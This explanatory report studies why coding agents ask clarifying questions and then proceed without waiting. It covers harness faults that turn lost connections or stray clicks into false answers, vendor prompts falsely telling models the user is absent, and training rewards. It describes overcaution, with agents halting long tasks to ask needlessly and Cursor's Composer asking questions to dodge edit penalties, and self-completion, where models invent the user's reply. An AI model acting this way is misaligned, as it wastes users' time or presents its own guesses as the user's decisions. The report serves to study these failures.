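4. The harness turns the empty result into text for the model, and uses the same text as for a real skip.
5. The model reads that the developer skipped the question, chooses JWT and starts work.
6. The developer selects session cookies and clicks Continue, but nothing is waiting for the answer any more.

Connections drop at irregular times, which fits the delays, and typing in the dialog would not prevent a drop. Each conversation would need its own connection, since otherwise one failure would have closed all the questions at once. The user could observe the last three steps, at least in part, but only Cursor could confirm the second and third, because they happen in its own systems.

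The fourth step causes the most damage. The harness could report a lost connection as an ordinary fault. But if it stores "no answer arrived" and "the user declined to answer" as the same empty value, it can't report to the model which one happened.

By August, Cursor's agent was meant to wait for the user's answer. A user of version 3.15.17 had mistaken this pause for a crash and reported that the agent froze during long runs. The reply in *Freezes on “Asking Questions” During Long Runs* explains that the loading indicator disappears because the turn pauses until the user answers or skips. Companies therefore receive complaints about agents that wait as well as about those that don't, and an agent that waits needs to show on the screen that it is waiting.

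### Stray clicks and false refusals

Claude Code has also registered accidental answers. In the discussion that Thariq joined, one user said that a question appeared while they were reading Claude's reply, and the program accepted an option before they got to it. Another replied that clicking on the terminal window to bring it to the front had counted as an approval, even when the click was nowhere near the question. A third had run into the same problem. Both disliked this because people click on a window to select it and don't expect a click in a text terminal to press anything.

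If a click selects an option in this way, the model receives a complete, normal answer. The harness did not fabricate the answer, because the user did click. The error is in the screen's design, and neither the model nor a later reader of the transcript could detect it.

A false report that the user declined to answer can instead stop the work. OrchestKit, a collection of add-on skills (sets of instructions for particular kinds of task) for Claude Code, documents such a fault in version 2.1.139. The question dialog sometimes reported "User declined to answer questions", and the skill that had opened it then aborted. OrchestKit's developers suspected a fault in how Claude Code handled input, but they could not reproduce it reliably. Their workaround replaces the dialog with a numbered list in plain text for 33 skills, including those for fixing reported bugs and submitting finished code.

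The false report resembles Cursor's, but Cursor's agent carried on while OrchestKit's skills stopped. The difference probably comes from the instructions and the wording of the reports. "Skipped" suggests the user doesn't mind which option the agent picks, while "declined" can also suggest the user doesn't want the task to continue. Stopping wastes time but doesn't commit the user to a decision.

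### Runs with nobody to ask

In headless mode, a script or another program runs the agent with no interactive screen. A company might use this mode to check new code every night. The model can still call the question tool if the harness offers it, but no user is there to see the question. The harness usually returns an error or a refusal instead of an answer, and the model may well treat that as an obstacle and choose for itself.

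The pause in Anthropic's Agent SDK prevents this if the program passes the question on to a person. But because one function handles both questions and permission requests, a programmer can easily reject questions by mistake. For example, the function might allow a short list of safe commands and refuse everything else. That rule is sensible for permissions, but AskUserQuestion isn't on the list, so the function refuses every clarifying question without a person seeing it.

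An application can also show the question after the agent has continued without an answer. If it shows a card with the options while the harness returns an error, the user sees a normal question and may spend time answering it. The card may then mark the answer as accepted, though the agent has already built something else.

Refusing is a much better default for permission prompts than for questions. On 6 November 2026 Anthropic added a setting that denies any tool call that would otherwise wait for permission, so that the turn can continue. If nobody is there to approve deleting a table, the table stays. Claude Code cancels certain other dialogs after a deadline and continues with a "no-action default", but Anthropic excludes AskUserQuestion from that rule. When the agent asks "JWT or session cookies?", the only way to leave things as they are is not to build the login.

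Anthropic has also limited how other software can interfere with an answer. On 9 November it updated Claude Code to reject an application's reply to a question in headless and SDK sessions if the reply sets afkTimeoutMs. Applications in those sessions can therefore no longer use this undocumented field to mark a question as resolved by the timer. In the cloud sessions of Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, the same update stopped hooks that run after AskUserQuestion from replacing the user's answer before Claude reads it.

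Claude Code's cloud sessions had a similar problem with requests from outside services. Such a service can ask the user to fill in a form, but until 31 October the harness could cancel the request without the user seeing it. Anthropic then added a card that lets the user complete or decline the form. Before that, the service might not have been able to tell whether the software had cancelled the request or the user had refused it.

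### When the model is right to continue

In each of these cases, what the model ought to do depends on what the harness told it:

| What happened | What the model receives | Is it accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's timer ran out on an untouched question | No response, the user may be away, use your judgment | Yes |
| Claude Code's timer ran out on a half-finished answer | The options selected so far | Partly: the user had not submitted them |
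| Cursor closed a question by mistake | The user skipped the question | No |
| Claude Code's question dialog failed | The user declined to answer | No |
| A click on the window selected an option | That option, as the user's choice | No |
| Nobody could answer in a headless run | An error or a refusal | It depends on the wording |

A model that carries on after a false skip from Cursor may be behaving correctly. A user who really presses Skip has seen the question and chosen not to answer it, which normally leaves the decision to the agent. The model should then pick a reasonable option and mention it in its summary. If developers trained it to check every skip with the user, it would pester people who meant to skip. It still couldn't identify the false skips, because real and false skips produce the same text, and only a change to the harness can fix that.

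Claude knew more when the timer ran out, because the message made clear that nobody had responded. It had also been told to proceed, so continuing was not disobedient. But "best judgment" left room for caution. Claude could have started with the parts of the web shop that don't depend on the login, or chosen the option that would be easier to change later. If Claude went straight to rewriting the login code, it decided how much to risk on a guess, even though the harness had ended the wait.

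The model has the most responsibility when the software returns an error. Suppose a headless run returns only "cannot display question". That message makes clear that the developer hasn't chosen, and it includes no instruction to continue. The model can stop with the question unanswered and explain what it needs. If it writes the JWT code instead, the decision is its own, unless it had standing instructions to keep going.

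This also makes self-answered questions harder to count. A researcher who reads only the conversation will mistake a false skip for the user's decision and a stray click for an answer. To catch these errors, the researcher needs a separate record of what happened on the screen, including when each question opened and closed and whether anyone pressed Skip.

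## What developers tell their models about stopping to ask

Many of an agent's standing instructions come from the company that makes it, and few users read them. In July 2026, Elliot Milco published one such instruction, which Claude Code had shown him, in *Proceed Without Asking*. He had spent a week frustrated that the agent kept going in directions he hadn't approved, and was trying to find out why.

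### The passage in Claude Code

The passage tells Claude that it is "operating autonomously", that the user isn't following along live and can't reply until the task is over, and that questions such as "Shall I…?" would therefore hold up the work. Claude should not ask before taking reversible actions that follow from the original request, and should stop only for destructive actions or "genuine scope changes the user must decide". It may offer follow-up work at the end, but it should not ask permission before starting.

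Suppose the developer who wants a login for the web shop is at the keyboard. Choosing between JWTs and session cookies destroys nothing, both options are within the scope of "add a login", and Claude can undo its edits to the code. Neither exception applies, so Claude should choose for itself. If it prints the question anyway, it has no reason to wait, because its instructions rule out a reply.

The passage conflates requests for permission with clarifying questions. It forbids only questions like "Shall I…?", but the reason given, that the user can't answer, applies equally to a clarifying question such as "JWT or session cookies?"

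Milco complains about unapproved work and over-interpreted requests, not about Claude answering its own questions. His post is evidence that the instruction exists, but only the instruction's wording suggests a link to self-answered questions.

He found the text in two places in Claude Code's program file, but the harness apparently adds it to the prompt only under certain conditions, which he couldn't identify. Claude reproduced the passage on his personal machine, but on his work account it replied that it didn't have it. That reply is weak evidence, since agents often describe themselves wrongly. The reproduced passage is stronger evidence, because a model is unlikely to match the text in the program file unless that text is in its prompt.

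Milco guesses that Anthropic was withholding the passage from business accounts or testing it on a fraction of users. The choice of model could also explain the difference. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic says Claude Code now has a different system prompt (the main block of standing instructions) for each model.

Milco was using Manual mode, Anthropic's new name for Claude Code's default permission setting, on the machine where the passage appeared. In that mode he had to answer permission prompts, but Claude Code told the model that he couldn't answer questions.

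### The setting Anthropic wrote it for

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide for developers who build on that model, recommends the same paragraph word for word for "complex asynchronous workloads". These are long jobs that run while the user does something else, and the claim about the user is usually true for them. Without the paragraph, the model sometimes announces its next step instead of taking it, or asks permission for a step the request already covered. Anthropic accepts that such pauses suit pair programming, in which a person and the agent work side by side. Milco's interactive sessions were much closer to pair programming than to an unattended job.

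In its guide, Anthropic attributes much of the effect to the opening sentence, which says the user is not watching, and advises developers to keep it as written. That sentence is false when the user is present. Anthropic also warns that the text can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests, and leaves developers to check this on their own tasks. It gives no figures for either effect.

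One of the instructions after the paragraph Milco quotes from the guide has the model check the last paragraph of its response before ending a turn. If it is a plan, a promise or a question, the model should "do that work now with tool calls". A model that has just written "JWT or session cookies?" would therefore start building. The developer would see an agent answering its own question, though the agent had only followed its instructions. The model may still stop if it is "blocked on input only the user can provide", but it has to judge whether a preference between two workable designs counts as such input.

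Anthropic offers a second block of text that handles this case better. It instructs the model to check in when different readings of the request would lead to materially different work. If a question comes up partway, the model should first do everything that doesn't depend on the answer. It should then state an assumption, or end the turn with the question if a wrong guess would be unsafe or make the work useless. However, in its guide, Anthropic tells developers who need a shorter prompt to use only the first block, which includes the claim that the user is absent but not the advice about ambiguity.

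Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* offered an earlier version of the wording for "autonomous pipelines", without the sentence about destructive actions and changes of scope. The guide also included a separate instruction to "ask and end the turn" when the work genuinely requires the user. That instruction addresses the failure in Antigravity, where the agent asked whether to proceed and edited the file in the same turn. The Claude Code passage covers when to stop but doesn't specify that stopping means ending the turn.

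For its models in general, Anthropic lets developers decide whether the model should stop to ask. Its *Prompting best practices* contains one sample prompt that makes Claude infer the most useful likely action and proceed, and another that keeps it from changing files until someone clearly tells it to. A user like Milco may learn of the developer's choice only by accident.

### Agents that stop too often

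Companies have a reason to write such instructions, because users also complain about agents that stop to ask too often. *Claude Opus Is Stopping Mid-Task and Asking If It Should Quit* describes complaints from spring 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 broke off long coding tasks to ask "should we stop here?" or to show a menu whose options included pausing and continuing later. The article is weak evidence, since it names no users and gives no count. Its suggestion that Anthropic had trained Claude to confirm before significant actions is a guess.

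Better evidence comes from Anthropic. In the interview with Willison, Wu gives the example of Claude reporting that it has finished two of five parts and asking whether to continue. Her answer is "Yes, please continue", and her team is building tests to catch this kind of behaviour. The guides for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both include remedies for it.

These questions have a predictable answer. A user who asked for five parts wants five parts, so pausing to ask wastes time. Longer tasks also make it less practical to ask about everything, because an agent that stopped at every point the request doesn't settle could hardly work overnight. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) calls these points "unknowns" and says Claude has to decide them based on its best guess of what the user wants.

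The complaints therefore justify telling the model not to ask permission twice, but not telling it that nobody can answer. The user who returned in the evening to find a question the model had asked early on might have been just as unhappy if it had built the wrong login system instead.

### OpenAI's guidance since GPT-5

OpenAI began with a more absolute rule. Its sample instruction for GPT-5, released in August 2025, told the agent not to ask the human to confirm or clarify assumptions, "as you can always adjust later". It told the agent to pick the most reasonable assumption, act on it and document it for the user afterwards. But adjusting later can take a lot of work. For example, once the rest of the shop depends on JWTs, restoring the old login file doesn't undo the choice.

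For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI changed its sample wording to "do not end your turn with clarifications unless truly blocked". Read literally, this restricts ending the turn but not asking questions. A model can comply by making the choice silently, which is presumably what OpenAI meant, or by asking "JWT or session cookies?" and continuing without a reply, which produces a self-answered question.

Later guides give the model more of a test for when to ask. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* includes a sample instruction to prefer progress over clarification unless the missing information "would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk". By this test, the model should clearly ask the login question, since the answer changes most of the code. The guide also advises developers to save words like "always" and "never" for rules that must always hold, and it treats asking for clarification as a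 judgement call.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* treats a request to build or fix something as permission to make local edits without asking first, but a request to explain or plan authorises no changes. The agent needs confirmation before it makes purchases, takes destructive actions, changes outside systems or materially expands the scope of the task. The guide warns that repeating "ask first" in a prompt can cause needless approval requests. It also advises developers to tell the model when an important ambiguity should trigger a question.

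GPT-6 Astra had the opposite problem. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the model is more likely than its predecessors to ask a question where they would have made an assumption, and it can stop when the user expects it to continue. OpenAI supplies prompts that encourage it to act. One tells the agent to complete all the authorised work before asking a clarifying question, so that the user approves "a concrete, reviewable result".

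That advice works well for publishing a site, because the user can inspect the finished pages before anyone else sees them. It works badly for a design choice, because by the time the developer has a login to review, the agent has already built it one way, and the developer can only accept it or ask for a second attempt.

The newest version, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, still leans towards action. Its sample prompt has the agent carry out the next steps itself if it is about to end the turn with a plan, or with a request for "a routine decision". It should stop to clarify only in four situations:

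- the scope of the task would change significantly
- the agent is concretely blocked
- the next action is irreversible or destructive
- there is a decision that the user needs to resolve.

The passage in Claude Code lacks the last item, which gives the model a reason to stop and ask about a preference even when no action is destructive and the scope stays the same. The item is somewhat circular, since the model must already know which decisions belong to the user. OpenAI advises developers to specify those decisions, but a developer can't list every one in advance.

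Elsewhere in the guide, OpenAI limits the agent to reasonable, reversible assumptions and has it state them. OpenAI offers its sample prompts about finishing tasks for work that can proceed without supervision. It words them as instructions for the agent and never claims in them that the user is absent. A developer who used them in an interactive product might get an agent that asks too little, but the agent would not have been falsely told that the user was absent.

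### The companies' statements of intended behaviour

Both companies also publish general statements of how they want their models to behave across products. Under the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, a model in an interactive setting, with a person present, should ask rather than guess when a request was noticeably unclear. If the developer marked the setting as non-interactive, the model should by default not ask.

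In September 2025 OpenAI added a section on long, independent work. It calls for an agreed scope of autonomy, covering which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for clarification or approval. A user who types "add a login" has agreed to very little of this, so the agent must infer the rest.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic acknowledges that stopping for human input on a long autonomous task can waste a lot of time. It wants Claude to look for reasonable ways around this, such as finding a way to put a question to a person or making its choices clear and reversible, while it keeps working productively. Anthropic asks for special caution before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

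For the login, Claude could either ask and work on the product pages in the meantime, or build with session cookies and flag the decision. Which option is reasonable depends heavily on whether the developer is around to reply, so Claude can judge this well only if the harness gives it accurate information about the developer.

### The passage with the user present

The parts of the passage fare differently when the developer is at the keyboard:

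| Part of the passage | With the developer present |
|---|---|
| The user isn't watching and can't answer | False |
| Asking will block the work | True only until the developer replies |
| Carry out reversible actions that follow from the request | Sensible for routine steps, but silent on choices between designs |
| Stop for destructive actions and changes of scope | Sound, but leaves out the user's preferences |
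| Don't ask permission before doing the work | Sensible if the request already gave permission |

The claim that the user cannot reply causes the problem, because it changes how a model should apply everything that follows. If Claude believes the claim, asking will seem pointless however much the answer matters. It could instead weigh the delay against the work of rewriting the login if it knew that a reply might take ten seconds. Claude Code's 60-second timer was more accurate, since it reported only that the user *may* be away.

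The passage fails Wu's standard that a prompt should be "actually 100% accurate". When her team reviewed Claude Code's prompt, it found instructions that were true about 90% of the time and misled the model the rest of the time. She advises softening such a prompt until it meets that standard, because the model receives the prompt every time.

An instruction can forbid redundant requests for permission without inventing a reason. A defender of the blunt wording could argue that a softer version would bring back "Shall I continue?", and Anthropic's remark about the opening sentence gives this some support. Neither company has published a comparison of the two approaches, so it isn't known how much less effective a truthful version would be.

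Milco's own remedy overcorrects. He added a section to his personal instructions file saying that the user is watching and can answer at any moment, which is false when he is away. It also requires Claude to ask him about every technical decision that has more than one defensible answer, which, read strictly, could include variable names. The section leaves Claude with two contradictory accounts of the same user, and Thariq said in Willison's interview that conflicts between instructions from different places can confuse Claude badly. Milco's most useful instruction is that Claude's turn ends at the pause and work resumes when he answers.

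A truthful instruction for an interactive session could read:

> The user started this session and may be watching. Don't ask permission for reversible steps that the request already covers. If a choice would materially change what the user gets, do the work that doesn't depend on it, then ask and end the turn. If you learn that nobody can answer, choose the option that is easier to change and report the choice.

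For a nightly job, the developer could replace the first sentence with a statement that nobody is there. The harness could also keep the statement up to date. *Autonomous Mode (Proactive)*, an unofficial reconstruction of another Claude Code prompt, describes a field that shows whether the user's terminal window is in focus. Claude should act more independently when the window is out of focus and collaborate more when it is in focus. The signal is rough because a developer reading about session cookies in a browser would count as away, but it can change when the developer comes back.

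## How training can favour going on over waiting

Researchers usually give two reasons why models guess when they should ask. In some training, raters judge a single reply at a time, and in other training, coding agents practise on tasks with no user to answer their questions. Both reasons explain well why a model wouldn't ask, but they explain less well why it would ask and then carry on without waiting for an answer.

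### Rating one reply at a time

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly. Raters compare several replies to the same conversation, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply a rater would choose. They then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher on the reward model. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the raters' comparisons without a separate reward model.

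Suppose a rater compares two replies to "add a login". One is finished code that uses JWTs, and the other is the question "JWT or session cookies?" The code looks complete. The question helps the developer get the kind of login they wanted, but only a turn later, after the rating is over.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) speculated that this was why models of the time so often assumed one reading of an ambiguous request. The paper proposed rating a clarifying question by the final answers it led to. It used short factual questions that different people had answered differently, and treated each answer as what one user wanted. A second model, playing the user, replied to the clarifying question, and the first model then gave its final answer. The clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer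 they expected. Direct answers won ties, to discourage pointless questions.

Zhang and colleagues trained three small models to ask better questions, once with the two-turn scores and once with an ordinary reward model built from 3.8 million single-reply preferences. They measured how well the final answers matched the expected ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models trained with the ordinary reward model scored 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5, a clear gain for only one of the three. Those trained with the two-turn scores reached 32.8, 36.5 and 33.9. Because all these models asked every time, the comparison shows that single-reply ratings are poor at picking out useful questions, not that they stop models from asking. When the researchers let one model choose whether to ask, it did only slightly better than choosing at random (24.3 against 23.4).

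In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) looked more directly at whether training reduces asking. They counted "grounding acts", the clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments that people use to check that they understand each other. They had GPT-3.5 write the expert's next message at each point in real conversations from emotional support, language teaching and persuasion. Its messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. In two of the three sets of conversations, it never asked a clarifying question.

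To find the cause, researchers trained an open model in stages. Training on example replies made no difference. The longer they then trained it on preferences, the less its clarifying questions matched the points where people had asked them (a correlation of −0.78). This correlation concerns timing, not frequency. The share of messages with a clarifying question showed no clear change (0.47% to 0.93%, well within the margin of error). The preference data may explain the decline, since 13.77% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. These preferences were synthetic, but grounding acts (moves that establish shared understanding) also became rarer in models that other researchers had trained on human ratings.

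The models in both studies are now long out of date. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), published a year later, illustrates the argument most clearly. A simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. In one reply, the assistant wrote the code at once and added steps the user hadn't requested, such as removing common words. In the other, it first asked about the user's preferences. A model judging helpfulness rated the first reply higher, although its code was wrong. Scoring only the code gave both replies zero, because the second didn't contain any yet.

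CollabLLM's own reward strongly preferred the question. It scores a reply m by the conversations that might follow:

reward(m) = E[R(conversation so far + m + future turns)]

R scores a whole conversation for success, brevity and engagement, and E is the average over continuations with a simulated user. Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%. It also answered fewer clear questions directly (72%, down from 90%), so part of what it learned was to ask more often in general. In a trial where 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%.

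### Training without a user

Coding agents also learn from tasks that software can score. The agent attempts a task many times, automated tests check each result, and training makes whatever it did in the better attempts more likely. An undated article by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describes simulated coding environments as the main way to train models like Composer, Cursor's coding model. They found the user the hardest part to simulate, much harder than the computer.

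If nobody plays the user, a question can't lead to an answer. Suppose the tests for the web shop's login accept only one design, and that an agent that guesses passes 60% of the time. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so guessing scores 0.6 on average. An agent that stops with a question has built no login and scores 0. If the agent stops with probability p, its expected score is

0.6 × (1 − p)

which is highest when p is zero. Training therefore removes stopping.

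Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times. It stops to ask a question in five attempts and guesses in the other five, and three of the guesses pass. If a pass scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the average is 0.3. Common training methods compare each attempt with that average, so the three successes count as +0.7 and the other seven attempts as −0.3. Asking a question therefore gets the same penalty as building a login that doesn't work. The guesses' 60% pass rate hardly matters, because any guess with some chance of passing scores higher on average than a question, which always scores zero.

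Now add a simulated user whose answer raises the success rate to 0.9, and charge 0.05 for asking. Stopping to ask scores 0.85 on average, so it beats guessing and training favours it instead. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* uses a reward of this kind (2025):

reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words

where α and β set the price of a question and of a word.

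But the simulated user has to be present often enough. If the agent can't tell whether anyone will answer, and a user is present in a share u of the tasks, asking scores 0.85u on average, which beats the 0.6 from guessing only if u is above about 0.71. An agent trained on mostly unattended tasks and a few interactive ones could therefore still learn to guess, unless the prompt makes clear which kind of task it is.

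An agent that can ask a user questions won't necessarily ask good ones. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewrote precise software tasks as vague ones and gave the agent a tool for asking a simulated user who knew the original wording. When the reward didn't account for the user's effort in answering, the agent asked more and more questions that the user couldn't easily answer.

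They fixed this by basing part of the agent's reward on its questions. The agent gained 0.05 if all its questions were easy to answer. It lost 0.1 for each one the user couldn't answer, and 0.5 for each one the user would have had to investigate. After training, it asked questions in every vague task, up from half, and still seldom asked in precise ones. When programmers tried it, 79% considered the number of questions about right, although some found the questions generic or excessive.

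Li, Wu and Meng (2026) had nearly the opposite problem in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*. They also provided a simulated user, but when they rewarded only correct answers, their model asked about just 8.7% of ambiguous questions, even though asking carried no penalty. This is probably because their model almost never asked at the start of training, whereas the one Sun and colleagues used already asked in half of the vague tasks. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that appears in some of the model's attempts, so if earlier training has nearly eliminated questions, adding a user later may not bring them back.

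Rewards can also make a model stop too often. Cursor trains Composer partly on how real users respond to it, and part of the reward came from the edits it made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. In the login example, suppose a broken login scores −2 instead of 0. Guessing then averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2, so stopping is better because it scores 0.

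Cursor's engineers changed the reward after noticing that Composer was editing much less. Their account is good evidence that rewards can change how often a commercial agent asks questions, and it is evidence against the claim that training always punishes stopping. Composer was asking partly to avoid a penalty, which is another reason not to treat a question as proof that the agent needs the answer.

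### Asking without stopping

So far, this explains agents that don't ask. To cover self-answered questions, the login example needs a third option, in which the agent writes "JWT or session cookies?" and starts building in the same turn:

| What the agent does | Average score without a user | Average score with a simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses silently | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Asks and stops | 0 | 0.85 |
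| Asks and carries on | 0.6 | 0.55 |

When there is no user in training, a model that asks a question and carries on scores as well as one that guesses silently, because the tests check only the code. Stopping to wait loses reward, so training removes the stop but doesn't discourage the question. The model may still ask because it picked up the habit from human conversations or is following an instruction. This is a plausible hypothesis for why agents answer their own questions.

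A stronger version of the hypothesis is that raters also like the question itself. A reply that checks the user's preference and also delivers working code might look both considerate and complete. The evidence above gives this little support. Shaikh and colleagues found that questions were rarer in preferred replies, and CollabLLM's helpfulness judge preferred the reply that didn't ask. But neither study separated replies that only ask a question from those that also do the work, which are the kind the hypothesis is about.

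Automatic replies could have a similar effect. When OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, asks for clarification during testing, a function stands in for the user and sends a standard message, according to OpenHands' *Evaluation harness*. In an example from All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, that message begins "Please continue working on the task on whatever approach you think is suitable".

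That is reasonable in a test without people. But if a company trained an agent with the same function, every question would get the same reply. The agent could learn that asking makes no difference and that the answer is always to go on. None of these sources shows a company training an agent this way.

Penalising questions is not enough to fix the problem. If the 0.05 penalty applied in training without a user, asking and then guessing would score 0.55 and guessing silently would score 0.6, so the agent would learn to guess without asking.

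A company could test the hypothesis by training a model without a user and saving copies at different points. Researchers would give each copy the same underspecified tasks, in a harness that waits whenever the model ends its turn. They would then count the turns that end with a question and the turns in which the model asks a question and then makes an edit that depends on the answer. If the hypothesis is right, the first count should fall as training goes on, while the second holds steady or rises. If both fall, training is removing questions altogether, and something else causes the self-answered questions.

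### CIGAsk and self-completed questions

The most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues, whose training method is called CIGAsk. Their main test uses questions about financial tables. For example, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The model can think, ask or answer. GPT-4o plays the user, who knows which year they mean.

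The model earns a reward for a correct final answer, plus two further terms. The first, counterfactual information gain, measures how much the user's reply helped:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

A frozen copy of the model supplies the probabilities, so the measure doesn't change during training. Suppose the model asks "Which year?" and the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8. The gain is log 4, or about 1.39. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, so the question is worth about 0.42. A vague question that gets a vague reply is worth close to nothing.

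The second term rewards the decision to ask. It relies on labels in the data that mark each question as ambiguous or clear:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

The model can earn the bonus only by asking when a question is ambiguous, because staying silent on a clear question earns no bonus.

Li and colleagues removed each term in turn from the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. The accuracy score runs from 0 to 1 and measures overlap with the correct answer:

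| Reward used in training | Accuracy score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer and both terms | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the information gain | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without the ambiguity bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Correct answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus mostly determines whether the model asks, and the information gain makes its questions more useful. The full version still asks too often. About 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so if the test has the same proportion, roughly six in ten of the model's clarifying questions are unnecessary. The same method did much better with Gemma-2-9B as the base model, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones.

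Removing the bonus also roughly doubled the share of questions that failed. In one of the two main kinds of failure, which the researchers call self-completion, the model writes a question and a plausible answer before the simulated user can reply. In the other, it restates the user's request instead of asking anything.

In self-completion, a model answers its own question. It occurred here under controlled conditions, so the researchers know exactly what the user did. Rewards seem to affect how common it is, but the results don't confirm that models carry on because stopping lowers their reward, since this training didn't penalise stopping to ask. The researchers don't report how many of the failures were self-completions. The behaviour is also closer to Claude inventing Dwyer's reply about the flights than to Gemini editing a file straight after "Shall I proceed?", and these were small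 models answering questions about tables rather than agents changing code.

It is also unclear why the bonus helps. The information-gain term already gives no extra reward for an answer the model wrote itself, because it measures only what the user's reply adds, and this term was still in place when the failures doubled. One possibility is that a model that asks more often in training also gets more practice at asking properly.

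### Rewarding the question instead of the task

Other researchers train a separate model to ask the questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (April 2026) did this for software engineering. Their 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, reads an incomplete bug report and asks questions before a coding agent starts work. A simulated user answers from the complete report.

The obvious reward would be whether the agent then fixes the bug. The researchers rejected it because every set of questions would need a full agent run of up to 30 steps, and the result wouldn't reveal which question had helped. They rewarded four properties of the questions instead:

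reward = ¼ × (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance)

Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer. Diversity penalises stock questions that would suit any bug. Answerability is the share of questions that the user could answer from the full report. Relevance gives more weight to the kinds of information that mattered most in an earlier experiment with 700 incomplete reports, above all error messages. A set of questions that fails one check scores nothing on the checks that follow, so a model can't earn credit for answerability by asking about information it has already read.

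On 250 incomplete bug reports, the agent fixed 22.4% without any questions and 41.6% when it had the full report. It fixed 36.8% with CLARITI's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's. The two were about equally useful, differing by only three bugs, but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions and GPT-5 asked 5.1. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left answerability out of the training, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than not asking.

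In June 2026, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, applied an idea close to CIGAsk's to agents that handle customer requests for a shop and an airline. Their reward measures how much an exchange helps a model predict the user's true goal:

reward = log P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log P(goal | conversation)

The reward divides each term by the length of the goal, so that long goals don't count for more. If the model doesn't ask, the two terms are equal and the reward is zero. An irrelevant exchange can make the goal harder to predict, which makes the reward negative. In the login example without a user, stopping to ask could never beat a guess. Here, asking can score higher than not asking, but only if the question is useful.

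Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, while the number of steps per task rose by only 0.3. A small model with 1.7 billion parameters asked the questions, 1.2 times per task.

Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding questions that another model judged to be good. In tests with one of the agents, the resulting model asked 2.9 times per task, compared with 1.3 for the model trained on information gain. With this model, the agent succeeded in 13.2% of tasks, compared with 15.4% when no questions were asked and 17.8% with the information-gain model. Nearly all of the drop was in the airline tasks, and there were only 50 of those, so its size is uncertain.

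Still, it shows that training on a judge's opinion can produce many unhelpful questions, which somewhat supports the idea that raters could encourage questions for show. However, the judge rated only the questions and did not choose between an agent that waits and one that carries on.

Most of these methods don't give the model any practice in waiting. Sun and colleagues' question tool returns the user's answer before the agent can continue. CLARITI finishes asking before the coding agent starts, and in the customer-service tests the simulated user replies before the agent's next action. In CIGAsk, the model could keep writing after its question, and the researchers found self-completion.

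To teach an agent to wait, training would have to let it carry on after asking, give it the user's answer only if it ended its turn, and score the work against what that user wanted. In the login example, asking and stopping would then score 0.85, compared with 0.55 for asking and carrying on.

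## When waiting is worth its cost

Waiting for an answer and guessing wrong both take up the user's time. Which takes more depends on the case, and in many cases simple arithmetic is enough to tell.

Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess matches what the user wants, L the cost of a wrong guess, and W the cost of waiting for the answer. Guessing loses L with probability 1 − p, so it costs (1 − p)L on average. If the answer settles the matter, waiting costs only W. Waiting therefore wins when

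(1 − p)L > W

Suppose the agent adding a login to the web shop is 70% sure that the developer wants JWTs, and a wrong guess would take 40 minutes to rework. Guessing would add an average of 0.3 × 40 = 12 minutes of rework, so the agent should wait 3 minutes for a reply but not 8 hours.

Now suppose a mistake would lose 10,000 minutes, perhaps because the agent is about to delete customer accounts that nobody has backed up. At the same 70% confidence, guessing loses 3,000 minutes on average, far more than the 480 minutes lost to an 8-hour wait. All figures in this example are illustrative.

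Decision theorists call the left-hand side the value of information: how much better they expect a decision to turn out if they get an answer first. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a general version to agents:

value of a question = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now

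Their agent asks only if this value outweighs the downside of asking. "JWT or session cookies?" is worth the full 12 minutes because the answer removes all the risk. A vague question is worth less, and a question is worth nothing if the agent would do the same thing whatever the user replied.

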